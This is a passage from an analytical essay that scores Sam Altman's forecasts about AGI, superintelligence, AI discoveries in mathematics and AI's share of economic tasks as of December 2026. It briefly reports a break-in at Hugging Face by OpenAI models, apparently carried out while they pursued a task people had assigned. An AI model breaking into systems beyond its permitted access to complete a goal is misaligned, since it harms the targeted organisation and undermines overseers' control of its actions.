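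Altman has not always said in which respects models will be smarter. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, quotes him from a podcast released on 6 December 2026 on what will happen as models "get much smarter than people", without that qualification. Sanders also reports that Altman wanted governments to limit how intelligent models may become relative to people. To enforce such a limit, a government would first have to decide which abilities count and how much each one counts, because a model like the one in the table is ahead of the executive on one average and behind on the other.

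## Have the nearer predictions from the interview come true?

Three of the predictions Altman made in Berlin can already be judged, at least provisionally. He expected that models at the end of 2026 would have seemed "quite surprising" in September 2025. He thought that within a couple of years it would become "very plausible" for AI to make discoveries that humans could not make on their own. He could easily imagine AI doing 30 to 40% of the economy's tasks "in the not very distant future". As of December 2026, the first has come true. The second has also come true, months early, though it is debatable whether the discoveries meet the standard he set for superintelligence. The third has no date and has not come true yet.

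### Surprising models by the end of 2026

For Altman to have been right, the newest models must do things that someone who knew GPT-5 well, and expected another year of rapid progress, would not have predicted. He would have been wrong if they were only somewhat better at the same things, because by September 2025 most people who followed AI already expected it to keep improving.

GPT-5 scored 9.9% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, according to ARC Prize. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports the new model's score as 95.0%. The surprise would have worn off early, though, because GPT-5.2 had already reached 52.9% in December 2025.

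The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, is closer to ordinary work. Its 240 projects come from freelancers on the website Upwork, who took a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5 hours per project, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the example of a client who wants an engagement ring redesigned around a stone with a different cut, with a 3D model and photorealistic images in two shades of gold. Three evaluators compare the AI agent's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

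| Model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.67% | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5% | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.25% | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The last score comes from *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for a model released on 9 November 2026. That model completed about 25 times as many projects as GPT-5.

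GPT-5 had fewer resources, however, with a limit of $30 per project. By July 2026 the Center for AI Safety was giving agents $50, or $150 for Fable 5, along with up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised the first one's work. GPT-5.5 also had these extra resources but completed only 15 projects, so they can't explain most of the rise.

A forecaster in late 2025 would probably have guessed far too low a score for November 2026. When Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects. If the forecaster had assumed that this rate would double every 196 days, as METR's time horizons had, the forecast would have been a little under 10%, and even that pace already seemed fast. The rate actually doubled about every three months.

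Prices also fell. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task, less than three months after Astra's release.

The models of late 2026 would presumably have surprised even Altman. Perhaps the best evidence is his own timetable. He expected discoveries beyond human reach to become plausible around September 2027, and AI was solving famous problems in mathematics a year before that.

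### Three famous problems in mathematics

Altman called his second prediction only "very plausible," so a sufficient test is whether AI has found something important that specialists had long sought without success. To meet his standard for superintelligence, AI would also have to find something that people could not have found without it, which is much harder to show.

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, which is defined by the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … and extended to complex numbers *s* for which the sum has no finite value. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that the function is zero only where the real part of *s* is 1/2, apart from the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. If he was right, the number of primes below any large number is very close to the value given by a known formula.

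On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had worked on with the company's model Claude. Alpöge guided the approach until, as he put it, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks that every step follows from earlier ones. Lean's community certified it the next day, after several independent checks.

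Someone reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need more than a year and a half to read the first proof. But the computer has checked the steps, so people only have to make sure that the statement at the end is the right one. Mathematicians had already written that statement. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes a project that added a formal version of the hypothesis to Mathlib, the library of mathematics that Lean users share. Five days after the first proof, a version of 76,000 lines appeared, which the same reader could finish in under three days. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that his computer checks confirmed both versions and a proof of the more general hypothesis for a family of related functions.

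The Navier–Stokes equations describe how the velocity and pressure of a fluid such as water change over time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a proof that a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth, or for an example of one that doesn't.

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published an example of a breakdown in the equations, in which the speed becomes infinite when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the example in 88 hours, a combined running time of about a hundred years. They proved the result, again with a computer check.

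The credit is in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen the work and says that the prompts Buckmaster typed into its coding tool over the preceding two months could not have influenced its model. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof, made with much help from AI, in which the fluid breaks down without any outside force. Tao (2026) discusses it in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*.

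A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices by the school method takes about *n*³ operations. Mathematicians wanted to find the lowest possible exponent for very large *n*, and over decades they had lowered the best known exponent from 3 to about 2.37.

OpenAI's answer, from November 2026, is that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. For *n* = 10,000, *n*³ is a trillion and *n*^(9/4) is a billion, although a method with a low exponent can still be slow in practice if each stage takes a lot of extra work. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains that OpenAI published the faster method in October, and that an AI-generated proof in November showed that no method can have a lower exponent. Outside researchers have since proved the October result for themselves. Many researchers had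 expected the exponent to be 2, not the value AI found.

### Could people have found these results on their own?

The Riemann hypothesis was open for 167 years, but that doesn't prove that people couldn't have solved it. Fermat's Last Theorem was open for more than 350 years before Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s. An AI that proved the theorem in 1990 would have seemed to pass Altman's test, even though a person was only a few years away from a proof.

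Human mathematicians were also still making progress in 2026. For more than a decade, the best result on small gaps between primes was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. OpenAI notes that Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered this to 240 when GPT-6 Astra helped bring it down to 186. The second reduction was nine times as large as the first, but people might eventually have reached 186 without Astra.

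"On their own" is also ambiguous. It could mean that people need AI to make the discovery, or that AI makes it without people. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a good candidate on the first reading, because Alpöge found it with AI after generations of mathematicians had failed without AI. It is a weaker candidate on the second, because Alpöge chose the direction for much of the work. If Buckmaster is right about Navier–Stokes, people also supplied the method that OpenAI's agents used. The matrix result is the best candidate of the three, because AI produced the proof and the answer contradicted what many experts believed.

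People also contributed less visibly, since a proof in Lean can build on anything in Mathlib, which volunteers have spent years expanding. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a workshop where mathematicians worked eight hours a day for five days to finish formalising the prime number theorem, a result from 1896. Later researchers and AI systems can reuse every piece of it. But human mathematicians have always built on earlier work too, and Wiles is still credited with proving Fermat's Last Theorem even though he used other people's results.

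For scoring purposes, Altman's forecast came true. He said such discoveries would become very plausible by about September 2027, and after November 2026 it is hard to argue that they are implausible. It is less certain whether AI has already made one, because that depends on what mathematicians would have done without it. Altman's wording about superintelligence was loose enough to allow for this uncertainty, since he said only that discoveries of this kind would "start to feel like" superintelligence.

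### From mathematics to the laboratory

Altman spoke of scientific discoveries, and mathematics is an unusually easy science for AI because a computer can check a proof. A company can run thousands of agents at once and keep the proofs that pass, but running more agents doesn't speed up a drug trial.

OpenAI published scores for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, released about ten weeks apart, on tests from several sciences.

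| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (mathematics) | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| Terminal-Bench Science (research on a computer) | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| GeneBench Pro (genetics) | 32.3% | 37.1% |
| MedChemBench (medicinal chemistry) | 47.4% | 49.3% |
| LifeSciBench (life sciences) | 59.9% | 60.3% |

The tests differ in difficulty, so 97.6% in mathematics and 37.1% in genetics can't be compared directly. The changes from one model to the next are more informative. Astra nearly tripled Sol's score on research tasks that an agent can do entirely on a computer, but scored hardly any higher on the chemistry and life science tests. This compares only two models, and later ones may do better.

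Some results do reach the physical world. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model designed three working electronic devices from scratch. (Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards.) In biology, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%, up from its predecessor's 79.1%, on a 24-hour test of designing binders, which are proteins that attach to a chosen target and can be a first step towards a drug. These skills are useful, but engineers and biologists also design circuits and binders, so neither result is a discovery that people couldn't make. Anthropic also lists solutions to two open problems in black hole physics, which come closer to what Altman had in mind. But those problems are theoretical, so the solutions are little evidence of what the model can do in laboratory work.

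If Altman's standard requires discoveries across the sciences, AI hadn't met it by December 2026. If one science is enough, there is a strong case that AI had met it in mathematics.

### AI's share of the economy's tasks

Altman's third prediction would be true if AI did 30 to 40% of the tasks that people are paid for, well enough that nobody has to redo them. He didn't say whether to count tasks by number, hours or pay. He also gave no date, so the prediction can't be proved wrong, and we can only judge how close it is to coming true.

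Surveys instead mostly measure how many people use AI. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, but only 16% used it every day. The 53% includes both someone who asks ChatGPT to polish three emails a year and a programmer who hands most of the day's coding to an agent.

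For AI to do 30% of all tasks, the 53% of employees who use it would have to hand over an average of 57% of their work (0.30 / 0.53). That seems unlikely, since most of them don't use it every day. Gallup's question would miss AI that runs without an employee taking part in each task, as it does in customer service at some companies. But there is no sign in the US Census Bureau's figures that this is common enough to make up the difference. According to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, from December 2026, those figures show that a quarter of businesses use AI at all. In computing and publishing the share is above 60%, so Altman's figure may be much closer to the truth in some industries than in others.

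Outside work, adoption has been faster. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that generative AI reached close to 53% of the population within three years, sooner than the personal computer or the internet did. This is again a count of users, many of whom use AI for things nobody would have been paid to do.

### What a score of 41.3% means

Fable 5.2's score of 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index is just above Altman's range, but it doesn't show that AI has already reached that range. The index measures what a model can do when somebody gives it a project, not the share of tasks in the economy that AI does. Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The Labor Cliff*, warns against reading the score as the share of jobs that AI will remove.

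Scale Labs also excluded projects that involve physical labour, take a long time to evaluate or require talking to the client. The remaining kinds of work probably make up less than 40% of the economy's tasks. Even if they made up 40%, an AI that could do 41.3% of them and nothing else could do about 17% of all tasks.

This may be too low, because the index counts whole projects and Altman was talking about tasks. If a project had five parts and the agent had the same independent chance of getting each one right, it would need to get about 84% of the parts right to complete 41.3% of the projects. An architect whose AI produces a good floor plan but a poor picture of the bathroom has still saved some time, even though the project counts as a failure. Measured by tasks, AI may already be able to do more than 30% of the work in the economy. That depends mostly on how much of the work outside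 the index it can do, and the index provides no evidence about that.

Brand and Burnham (2026) discuss the index and two similar benchmarks in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They expect higher scores to go along with more useful AI, but the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score would not mean that AI could take over an entire digital profession. As in GDPval, the agent gets everything it needs with the brief.

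The Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. They could finish some digital art and coding work in minutes that took a person hours, but still failed at jobs that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music. So employers also can't simply start models on short tasks and work up to long ones.

Another obstacle is that AI isn't good enough at checking work to replace people. The Center built an automatic judge and adjusted it until it agreed with human evaluators about older models. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A client who looked only at the picture might have paid for the project. If an employee has to open every file to catch such problems,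 AI has done less of the task than it seems.

### Signs of work changing hands

If AI were taking over many tasks, employers should need fewer people to do them. Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, looked for this effect in 34.8 million American job postings. Few companies disclose how much they use AI agents, so the study estimates each firm's exposure from how closely its share price tracks weekly agent use across the economy. Firms whose exposure was one standard deviation higher had 2.11% lower growth in postings over the next six months, and 3.20% lower over nine.

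The effect was larger after the release of Claude Code 2.0, a programming tool that made agents much more capable. Firms with one standard deviation more exposure beforehand had 4.73% lower growth in postings over the following six months. The decline was concentrated in non-senior jobs and was not statistically significant for senior ones. After accounting for agents, the study found no such link for general AI use. This fits the distinction between using AI and having AI do the task, because an agent can finish a job by itself.

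Even so, the link between agents and hiring is indirect. Investors may expect changes from agents that haven't happened yet, and a company may stop hiring because it expects to need fewer people later. A drop of a few per cent in the growth of job postings is also much smaller than 30% of tasks, but the two need not move together. If AI did 30% of everyone's tasks, employers might hire fewer people or ask the same people to do more.

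OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found signs of the second possibility in the market that the Remote Labor Index drew on. Demand for freelance services was shifting, clients were combining skills in new ways, and projects related to AI had larger budgets and involved more work. This partly supports the view Altman expressed in Berlin that it is more useful to think about tasks than about jobs, but the study doesn't establish what share of the tasks AI was doing.

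The share will probably rise gradually. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers of how well AI did on more than 6,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's list of occupations. They found that AI mainly improves at most kinds of work together, rather than suddenly mastering a few at a time. All the tasks were text-based and could be attempted by a language model, so the finding doesn't cover nursing or plumbing. For office work, it suggests that there may be no particular month in which AI reaches 30%, and that to detect when it has, researchers would have to ask people which tasks AI finished for them, not only whether they use it.

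## Has Altman changed his definition of AGI or his date?

Altman has changed both, although he has never formally given up the charter's definition. In January 2025 he expected AGI during Donald Trump's term as president, which ends in January 2029. By August 2026 he expected OpenAI to have a system it would call AGI before the end of that year. In between, he said the term wasn't very useful, suggested the milestone had already passed, and told a magazine that OpenAI had more or less built AGI, which he took back a few days later. His dates for superintelligence have been steadier since the Berlin interview. He has used "singularity" so loosely that it's hard to infer a date from it.

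### From "confident" to "whooshed by"

Altman was already playing down AGI in December 2024, when he guessed at a New York Times conference that it would arrive sooner than most people thought and "matter much less". In *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI*, Heath contrasted this with OpenAI's claim, made less than two years earlier, that AGI could "elevate humanity". A system that did most of the world's paid work would surely matter a great deal, so Altman either had something weaker in mind or expected companies to be slow to use it.

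A month later he wrote on his blog that OpenAI was confident it knew "how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". Fortune (2025) reports that he also thought the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year. He did not explain which traditional definition he meant. The charter's is the obvious candidate, but the newsletter enlightenedspectator points out that in a February 2023 essay on OpenAI's website he had defined AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", which does not mention autonomy or paid work. By 20 January, teasers from OpenAI employees had convinced some fans that the company had already built AGI, and Altman told them to cut their expectations "100x".

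In August 2025, just after the launch of GPT-5, Altman told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term" because people and companies meant different things by it. *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) contrasted that remark with Altman's January post. Yet Altman still used the term that month, telling reporters that GPT-5 fell short of AGI because it couldn't learn continually.

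Altman tried out a different test in Berlin on 24 September, the day before the WELT interview. At the Axel Springer award ceremony he spoke with the physicist David Deutsch, who doubts that language models are on the way to general intelligence. Altman asked him to imagine a future GPT-8 that had worked out quantum gravity, a theory physicists have sought for decades to reconcile Einstein's account of gravity with quantum mechanics, and that could explain why it had chosen the problem and how it had solved it. Deutsch said that would convince him, and Altman accepted it as the test.

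The next day Altman told Burgard that discoveries humans couldn't make on their own would start to feel like superintelligence, which is well beyond AGI. He had used much the same achievement as the mark of AGI the day before.

By December, Altman was ready to drop the term AGI. On the Big Technology Podcast, he suggested that AGI might already have "whooshed by" and complained that "we never defined that", according to Windows Central. OpenAI had defined it in 2018, but without a test, so AGI could arrive without anyone noticing.

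### "A spiritual statement"

Altman's boldest claim appeared in February 2026, in the Forbes profile *The Alchemist of AI* (February/March 2026), which quotes him as saying that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later he told the magazine that he had meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one". He said AGI would still take "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs", though probably not a big one. Many reports left out this clarification, but The Verge's *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* includes it.

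Forbes put the claim to Satya Nadella, who heads Microsoft, OpenAI's largest early investor. According to iTiger's *Sam Altman's Expanding Empire*, Nadella thought AGI was still quite far away and said it wasn't up to him or Altman to declare it.

Two weeks later, in a public conversation at an AI summit in New Delhi, Altman said that AGI felt "pretty close at this point" and that he found the pace of development stressful (Tech Newsday, *Sam Altman says world “not prepared” as AGI feels close*, 2026). Within about three weeks, he had said that AGI was basically built, many breakthroughs away, and pretty close. The last two statements are compatible if a laboratory makes several medium-sized breakthroughs a year. The first is compatible with them only if AGI has been built in a "spiritual" sense.

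His speech at the summit on 19 February matters more for the 2030 forecast. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI might be only a couple of years away from "early versions of true superintelligence". He said that at some point in its development, superintelligence would run a major company better than any executive could, "certainly me", but he did not say that the early versions would do so. This is a harder standard than the one he gave in Berlin, because running a company takes many abilities at once, while a discovery in physics may take only a few.

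Outlook Business reports a second date from the speech. Altman said that by the end of 2028, more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them. This is a forecast about quantity rather than superintelligence. Depending on how one measures capacity, a company could fulfil it by running enough copies of a fairly ordinary model.

### What the word was worth to Microsoft

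Nadella had a contractual reason to care who declared AGI. Microsoft had invested at least $13 billion in OpenAI, and under the original terms its licence to OpenAI's technology excluded anything that qualified as AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI. The clause was meant to keep one investor from controlling such an important technology, but it also gave OpenAI a commercial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute it.

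The companies apparently had a second definition. enlightenedspectator cites a report by The Information, based on documents it obtained, that one of their agreements defined AGI as a system capable of generating $100 billion in profits. The agreement itself isn't public. Accountants could apply that test, unlike the charter's, but it measures profit rather than capability. Apple's iPhone has earned far more than $100 billion without being intelligent, and a system that outperformed people at most work might never earn that much if competitors drove prices down.

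Under new terms dated 28 October 2025, OpenAI could no longer decide alone that it had reached AGI, since a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even after AGI. However, its share of OpenAI's revenue would last only until the panel confirmed AGI, and its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first. A declaration was still worth a great deal of money, but Altman couldn't trigger it with a public remark, so Nadella was describing the contract accurately when he told Forbes that it wasn't for him or Altman to declare AGI.

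On 27 April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote their agreement again and deleted the AGI clause. From then on OpenAI could call a model AGI without affecting what it owed Microsoft. OpenAI's president welcomed the "AGI era" a little over four months later.

The clause in the contract can't have restrained Altman much, because he made the claim to Forbes while it was still in force, although the order of events fits the idea that the contract had been holding OpenAI back. The change probably matters more for how readers should take the word "AGI". Since April 2026, an official declaration would no longer start a formal process with outside experts, and no panel would have to agree.

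### From July to December 2026

Five weeks after Fortune reran the 2030 forecast, Altman made a much stronger claim on the podcast Relentless: "We are now, like, in the singularity." Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), who had also written up the Berlin interview, quotes the remark in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*.

"Singularity" usually means a point after which AI improves so quickly that people can no longer predict or control what happens. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, who popularised the idea, expected human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of humans and machines around 2045. Altman's 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* instead describes a gradual change in which each new ability soon seems routine. By this description, almost any impressive model can be a sign that the singularity has arrived, and it is hard to say what would be evidence against it.

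The podcast came out days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, and ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) reported on them together. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the break-in wasn't proof of a singularity. The models had been trying to finish a task people had given them and had not set their own goals, and OpenAI could still shut them down.

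In an episode of *Invest Like the Best* dated 28 July, Altman went back to talking about AGI, which 龙 reports he considered very near. He also said that GPT-5.6 would have looked like AGI to OpenAI's team in 2019. That is probably true, because GPT-2, their model at the time, could write only a few paragraphs of passable prose, and people raise their standards as they get used to new technology. But the charter was already a year old, and after their initial surprise the team could have used its definition to ask whether GPT-5.6 outperformed people at most paid work. They would have found a lot of work it couldn't do.

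The first firm date came in August, when TIME published Heath's long interviews with OpenAI's leaders in *Inside OpenAI’s Reboot* (2026). According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* (2026), Altman told TIME that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system it would call AGI by the end of 2026. He also said he expected Astra, then unreleased, to be the first model that "actually invents new things in a way that matters", which he called "a very AGI-like thing".

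The forecast names a month but is vague about nearly everything else. The system would be internal, so outsiders couldn't test it, and OpenAI would decide what to call it. Latent Space's *OpenAI to reach AGI bar by end-2026* (2026) began tracking the prediction, although it says the site normally avoids AGI timelines because they are so ill defined and unaccountable. Altman's remark about Astra is closer to the Deutsch test than to the charter's definition, because it concerns invention rather than paid work.

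When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, the line "Welcome to the AGI era" came from Greg Brockman, not Altman. Brockman also put it more mildly, saying it was "not unreasonable to feel" that this era had begun, as quoted in Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. Twelve days later, in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), editor-in-chief Alyson Shontell read Altman a close paraphrase of the charter's definition and asked if he agreed. He said yes, but added that many people had very different definitions, and that arguing about whether AI was there yet could become pedantic and distract from how much was happening.

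He has a point about the public debate, but OpenAI can't keep its charter's promise about rivals without deciding what "close to AGI" means.

In June 2025, Altman opened *The Gentle Singularity* by declaring that "we are past the event horizon". On the a16z podcast, released on 6 December by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, he said humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", as Sanders reports. Taken literally, his remarks put the singularity in the past in June 2025, in the present in July 2026 and in the future in December. He presumably uses the word to say that things are moving very fast, so it would be a mistake to read a timetable into it.

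### OpenAI's dates for automated research

OpenAI has kept another pair of dates fixed, which makes them easier to follow. In October 2025, on the day of the new Microsoft terms, Altman announced goals of an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He added that OpenAI might "totally fail".

In August 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that Astra was the research intern, according to Latent Space. The official announcement followed on 6 September in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI says its measurements show that it has reached this goal, and that it is making strong progress towards the second goal.

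The figures show how much OpenAI's researchers now rely on agents. By mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day of human work in the research organisation. Until June, they had run for fewer hours in total than people worked. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. One team stopped holding sessions to help colleagues with failed experiments, and attendance fell at other teams' sessions.

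These numbers measure activity, though, and an agent can run all night without achieving anything. The researchers also ran more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, but they had more computing power too. The success rates are more informative, and they generally rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths, as judged by an AI system. Yet over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI's definition allows for that, since an intern works under direction. The interventions still leave some doubt about how well the system handles tasks of a few days, and most of those six months came before Astra was in wide use.

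Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning, and people still chose the priorities and judged the results. So although OpenAI has met its first goal on time by its own definition, the system is not "highly autonomous" in the charter's sense.

The second goal fits awkwardly with what Altman told TIME. If OpenAI has AGI at the end of 2026 and an automated AI researcher in March 2028, then for about 15 months it will have a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work but can't do an AI researcher's job. That is possible, because AI research is a tiny part of the economy and OpenAI's researchers are unusually good at it. But the job is largely programming, mathematics and running experiments on computers, which models do best, so it would be odd for a system to master accounting, sales and hospital administration first. The simplest explanation is that the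 AGI Altman expected by December was less capable than the charter describes.

### Which of them moved?

The table lists the dated forecasts. The first comes from an essay Altman published in September 2024.

| Date of statement | What he was forecasting | When he expected it |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Superintelligence | Possibly in "a few thousand days" |
| January 2025 | AGI | Probably before January 2029 |
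| September 2025 | Discoveries humans can't make alone | Very plausible by about September 2027 |
| September 2025 | "Extraordinarily capable" models | Very surprised if not by 2030 |
| February 2026 | Early versions of true superintelligence | Possibly about February 2028 |
| August 2026 | An internal system OpenAI would call AGI | End of 2026 |

Two thousand days from September 2024 is March 2030, and three thousand is December 2032. Altman's date for superintelligence had therefore moved at least two years earlier by the time he spoke in New Delhi. All of that change had happened by the Berlin interview. He said "a couple of years" in both Berlin and New Delhi, so his date moved five months later between the two.

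Altman's date for AGI came forward by as much as two years between January 2025 and August 2026. Part of this change must reflect real progress. He told Fortune in September that he had not expected AI to solve the Navier–Stokes problem so soon, and a surprise like that is a good reason to shorten a forecast. But OpenAI kept its March 2028 date for an automated researcher during the same period, and it should have moved that date too if it had come to expect everything two years sooner. Perhaps the company preferred to keep a public target it was sure of meeting. More likely, a good part of the change in Altman's date came from a less demanding definition of AGI.

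Altman hasn't adopted a new definition of AGI. He agrees with the wording in OpenAI's charter when somebody reads it to him, but his test varies from one conversation to the next. Over two years, his tests have included continual learning, a theory of quantum gravity, the reactions of his colleagues in 2019, and inventing things that matter. Some are harder to meet than the charter's test, and some are easier. None measures how much of the world's paid work a system can do, which is the charter's only criterion.

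There is no dated forecast by Altman from June 2026, when Fortune reprinted the 2030 forecast, so the forecast has to be compared with what he said before and after. By February, 2030 was no longer right as a best estimate, because he thought early superintelligence might be two years away. It had arguably never been his best estimate, only an outer limit, and nothing he said before the reprint withdrew that limit. Nine weeks after the reprint, he expected AGI within the year, and by late November AI had produced mathematics that generations of specialists had failed to find. A reader who took the forecast as Altman's current view in June 2026 would have thought him roughly two years more cautious than he was.

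In December he became less willing to give dates. According to Sanders, he told the a16z hosts that he couldn't make a confident prediction about 2029. He also wasn't very confident that people would be safe if a company let AI improve itself without human involvement, and he wanted limits on "how fast and how far" that could go. He said this was hard for him to accept as a "natural-born tech accelerationist". With such limits, the arrival of superintelligence would depend partly on what governments allowed, so a forecast based on the pace of research could be wrong even if the research went well.

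How long a limit would delay work depends on what it covers. OpenAI saw this on a small scale in August, when it restricted work on Astra after early signs that the model might have critical hacking abilities. The following week, the computing power its researchers used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. They shifted computing power to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop.

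## How much weight does Altman's forecast deserve?

Altman's record gives more reason to trust him about what models will be able to do than about how quickly they will change the economy. In forecasts he made outside the Berlin interview, he was right that AI would produce new insights in 2026, partly right about agents in 2025, and wrong about how fast GPT-4 would upend the software industry. This record is short, and he has strong financial reasons to predict rapid progress. But by late 2026 some people outside the AI companies were making bolder forecasts than his Berlin forecast.

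### Predictions he made elsewhere

| When | What Altman expected | How sure he sounded | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, after GPT-4 | Rapid upheaval in the software industry | Not on record | Much slower than he expected |
| January 2025 | First agents join the workforce and change companies' output in 2025 | "May" | True of programming, not of most other work |
| June 2025 | Systems that can figure out novel insights in 2026 | "Will likely" | True |
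| June 2025 | Robots that can do tasks in the real world in 2027 | "May" | Not yet due |
| August 2026 | An internal system OpenAI would call AGI by the end of 2026 | Expected it | Not yet due |

Altman forecast in a January 2025 blog post, *Reflections*, that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies". A year later the computer scientist Cal Newport concluded in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* that this had not happened. Agents had become very good at programming, but there was nothing comparable for other kinds of work. OpenAI's product chief had promised that ChatGPT would fill out paperwork and book hotel rooms. In one of Newport's examples, ChatGPT Agent spent 14 minutes failing to pick an option from a drop-down menu on a property website.

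Newport's verdict is a little harsh, because Altman wrote only about the "first" agents, and programmers did use agents at work in 2025. Newport also wrote that nobody knew how to build the promised digital employees. That looked less certain by November 2026, when the best agent completed 41.3% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. There is now some evidence of a change in a company's output too. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) reports that METR staff spent three months at Anthropic and found that the company was progressing on well-scoped tasks at twice the pace of a year earlier. METR thought most of the acceleration probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. But Anthropic is an AI company, and this was a year after Altman's date.

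Altman's forecast for 2026 did much better and, if anything, was too cautious. He wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that the year would "likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights". Even a small discovery would have met that forecast, and by November AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, describes how quickly this happened. Earlier in 2026, models were solving open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and sceptics could still say that perhaps no human had seriously tried those. The Navier–Stokes result followed, and Altman told Fortune he had not expected it so soon.

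The robot forecast will be hard to score because it is so vague. A robot vacuum cleaner already does a task in the real world, but Altman presumably meant robots that can do many different tasks. In July 2026 he predicted that ordinary people would be able to tell a robot what to do sometime between mid-2028 and mid-2029.

His choice of words also limits what his record can show. Forecasters often grade themselves with the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability they gave, *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and lower scores are better. If "may" means 50%, the score is 0.25 whatever happens, the same as for guessing. If "will likely" means 75%, Altman scores 0.06 for the novel insights and would have scored 0.56 if there had been none. So of his three dated forecasts from 2025, only the one about insights risked much of his reputation.

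### Why the software industry changed slowly

Altman volunteered his mistake about GPT-4 on David Senra's podcast in August 2026. Senra had quoted Tobi Lütke, the head of the online shopping company Shopify, who expected 2026 to be the year when every business was up for grabs. Altman disagreed a little, saying that many software businesses were up for grabs but that he had expected this soon after GPT-4. The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment* quotes him explaining that "the economy just has so much inertia" and reports his view that people keep buying from the same companies. As a boy he had seen people keep visiting the video rental chain Blockbuster after Netflix began posting DVDs to their homes.

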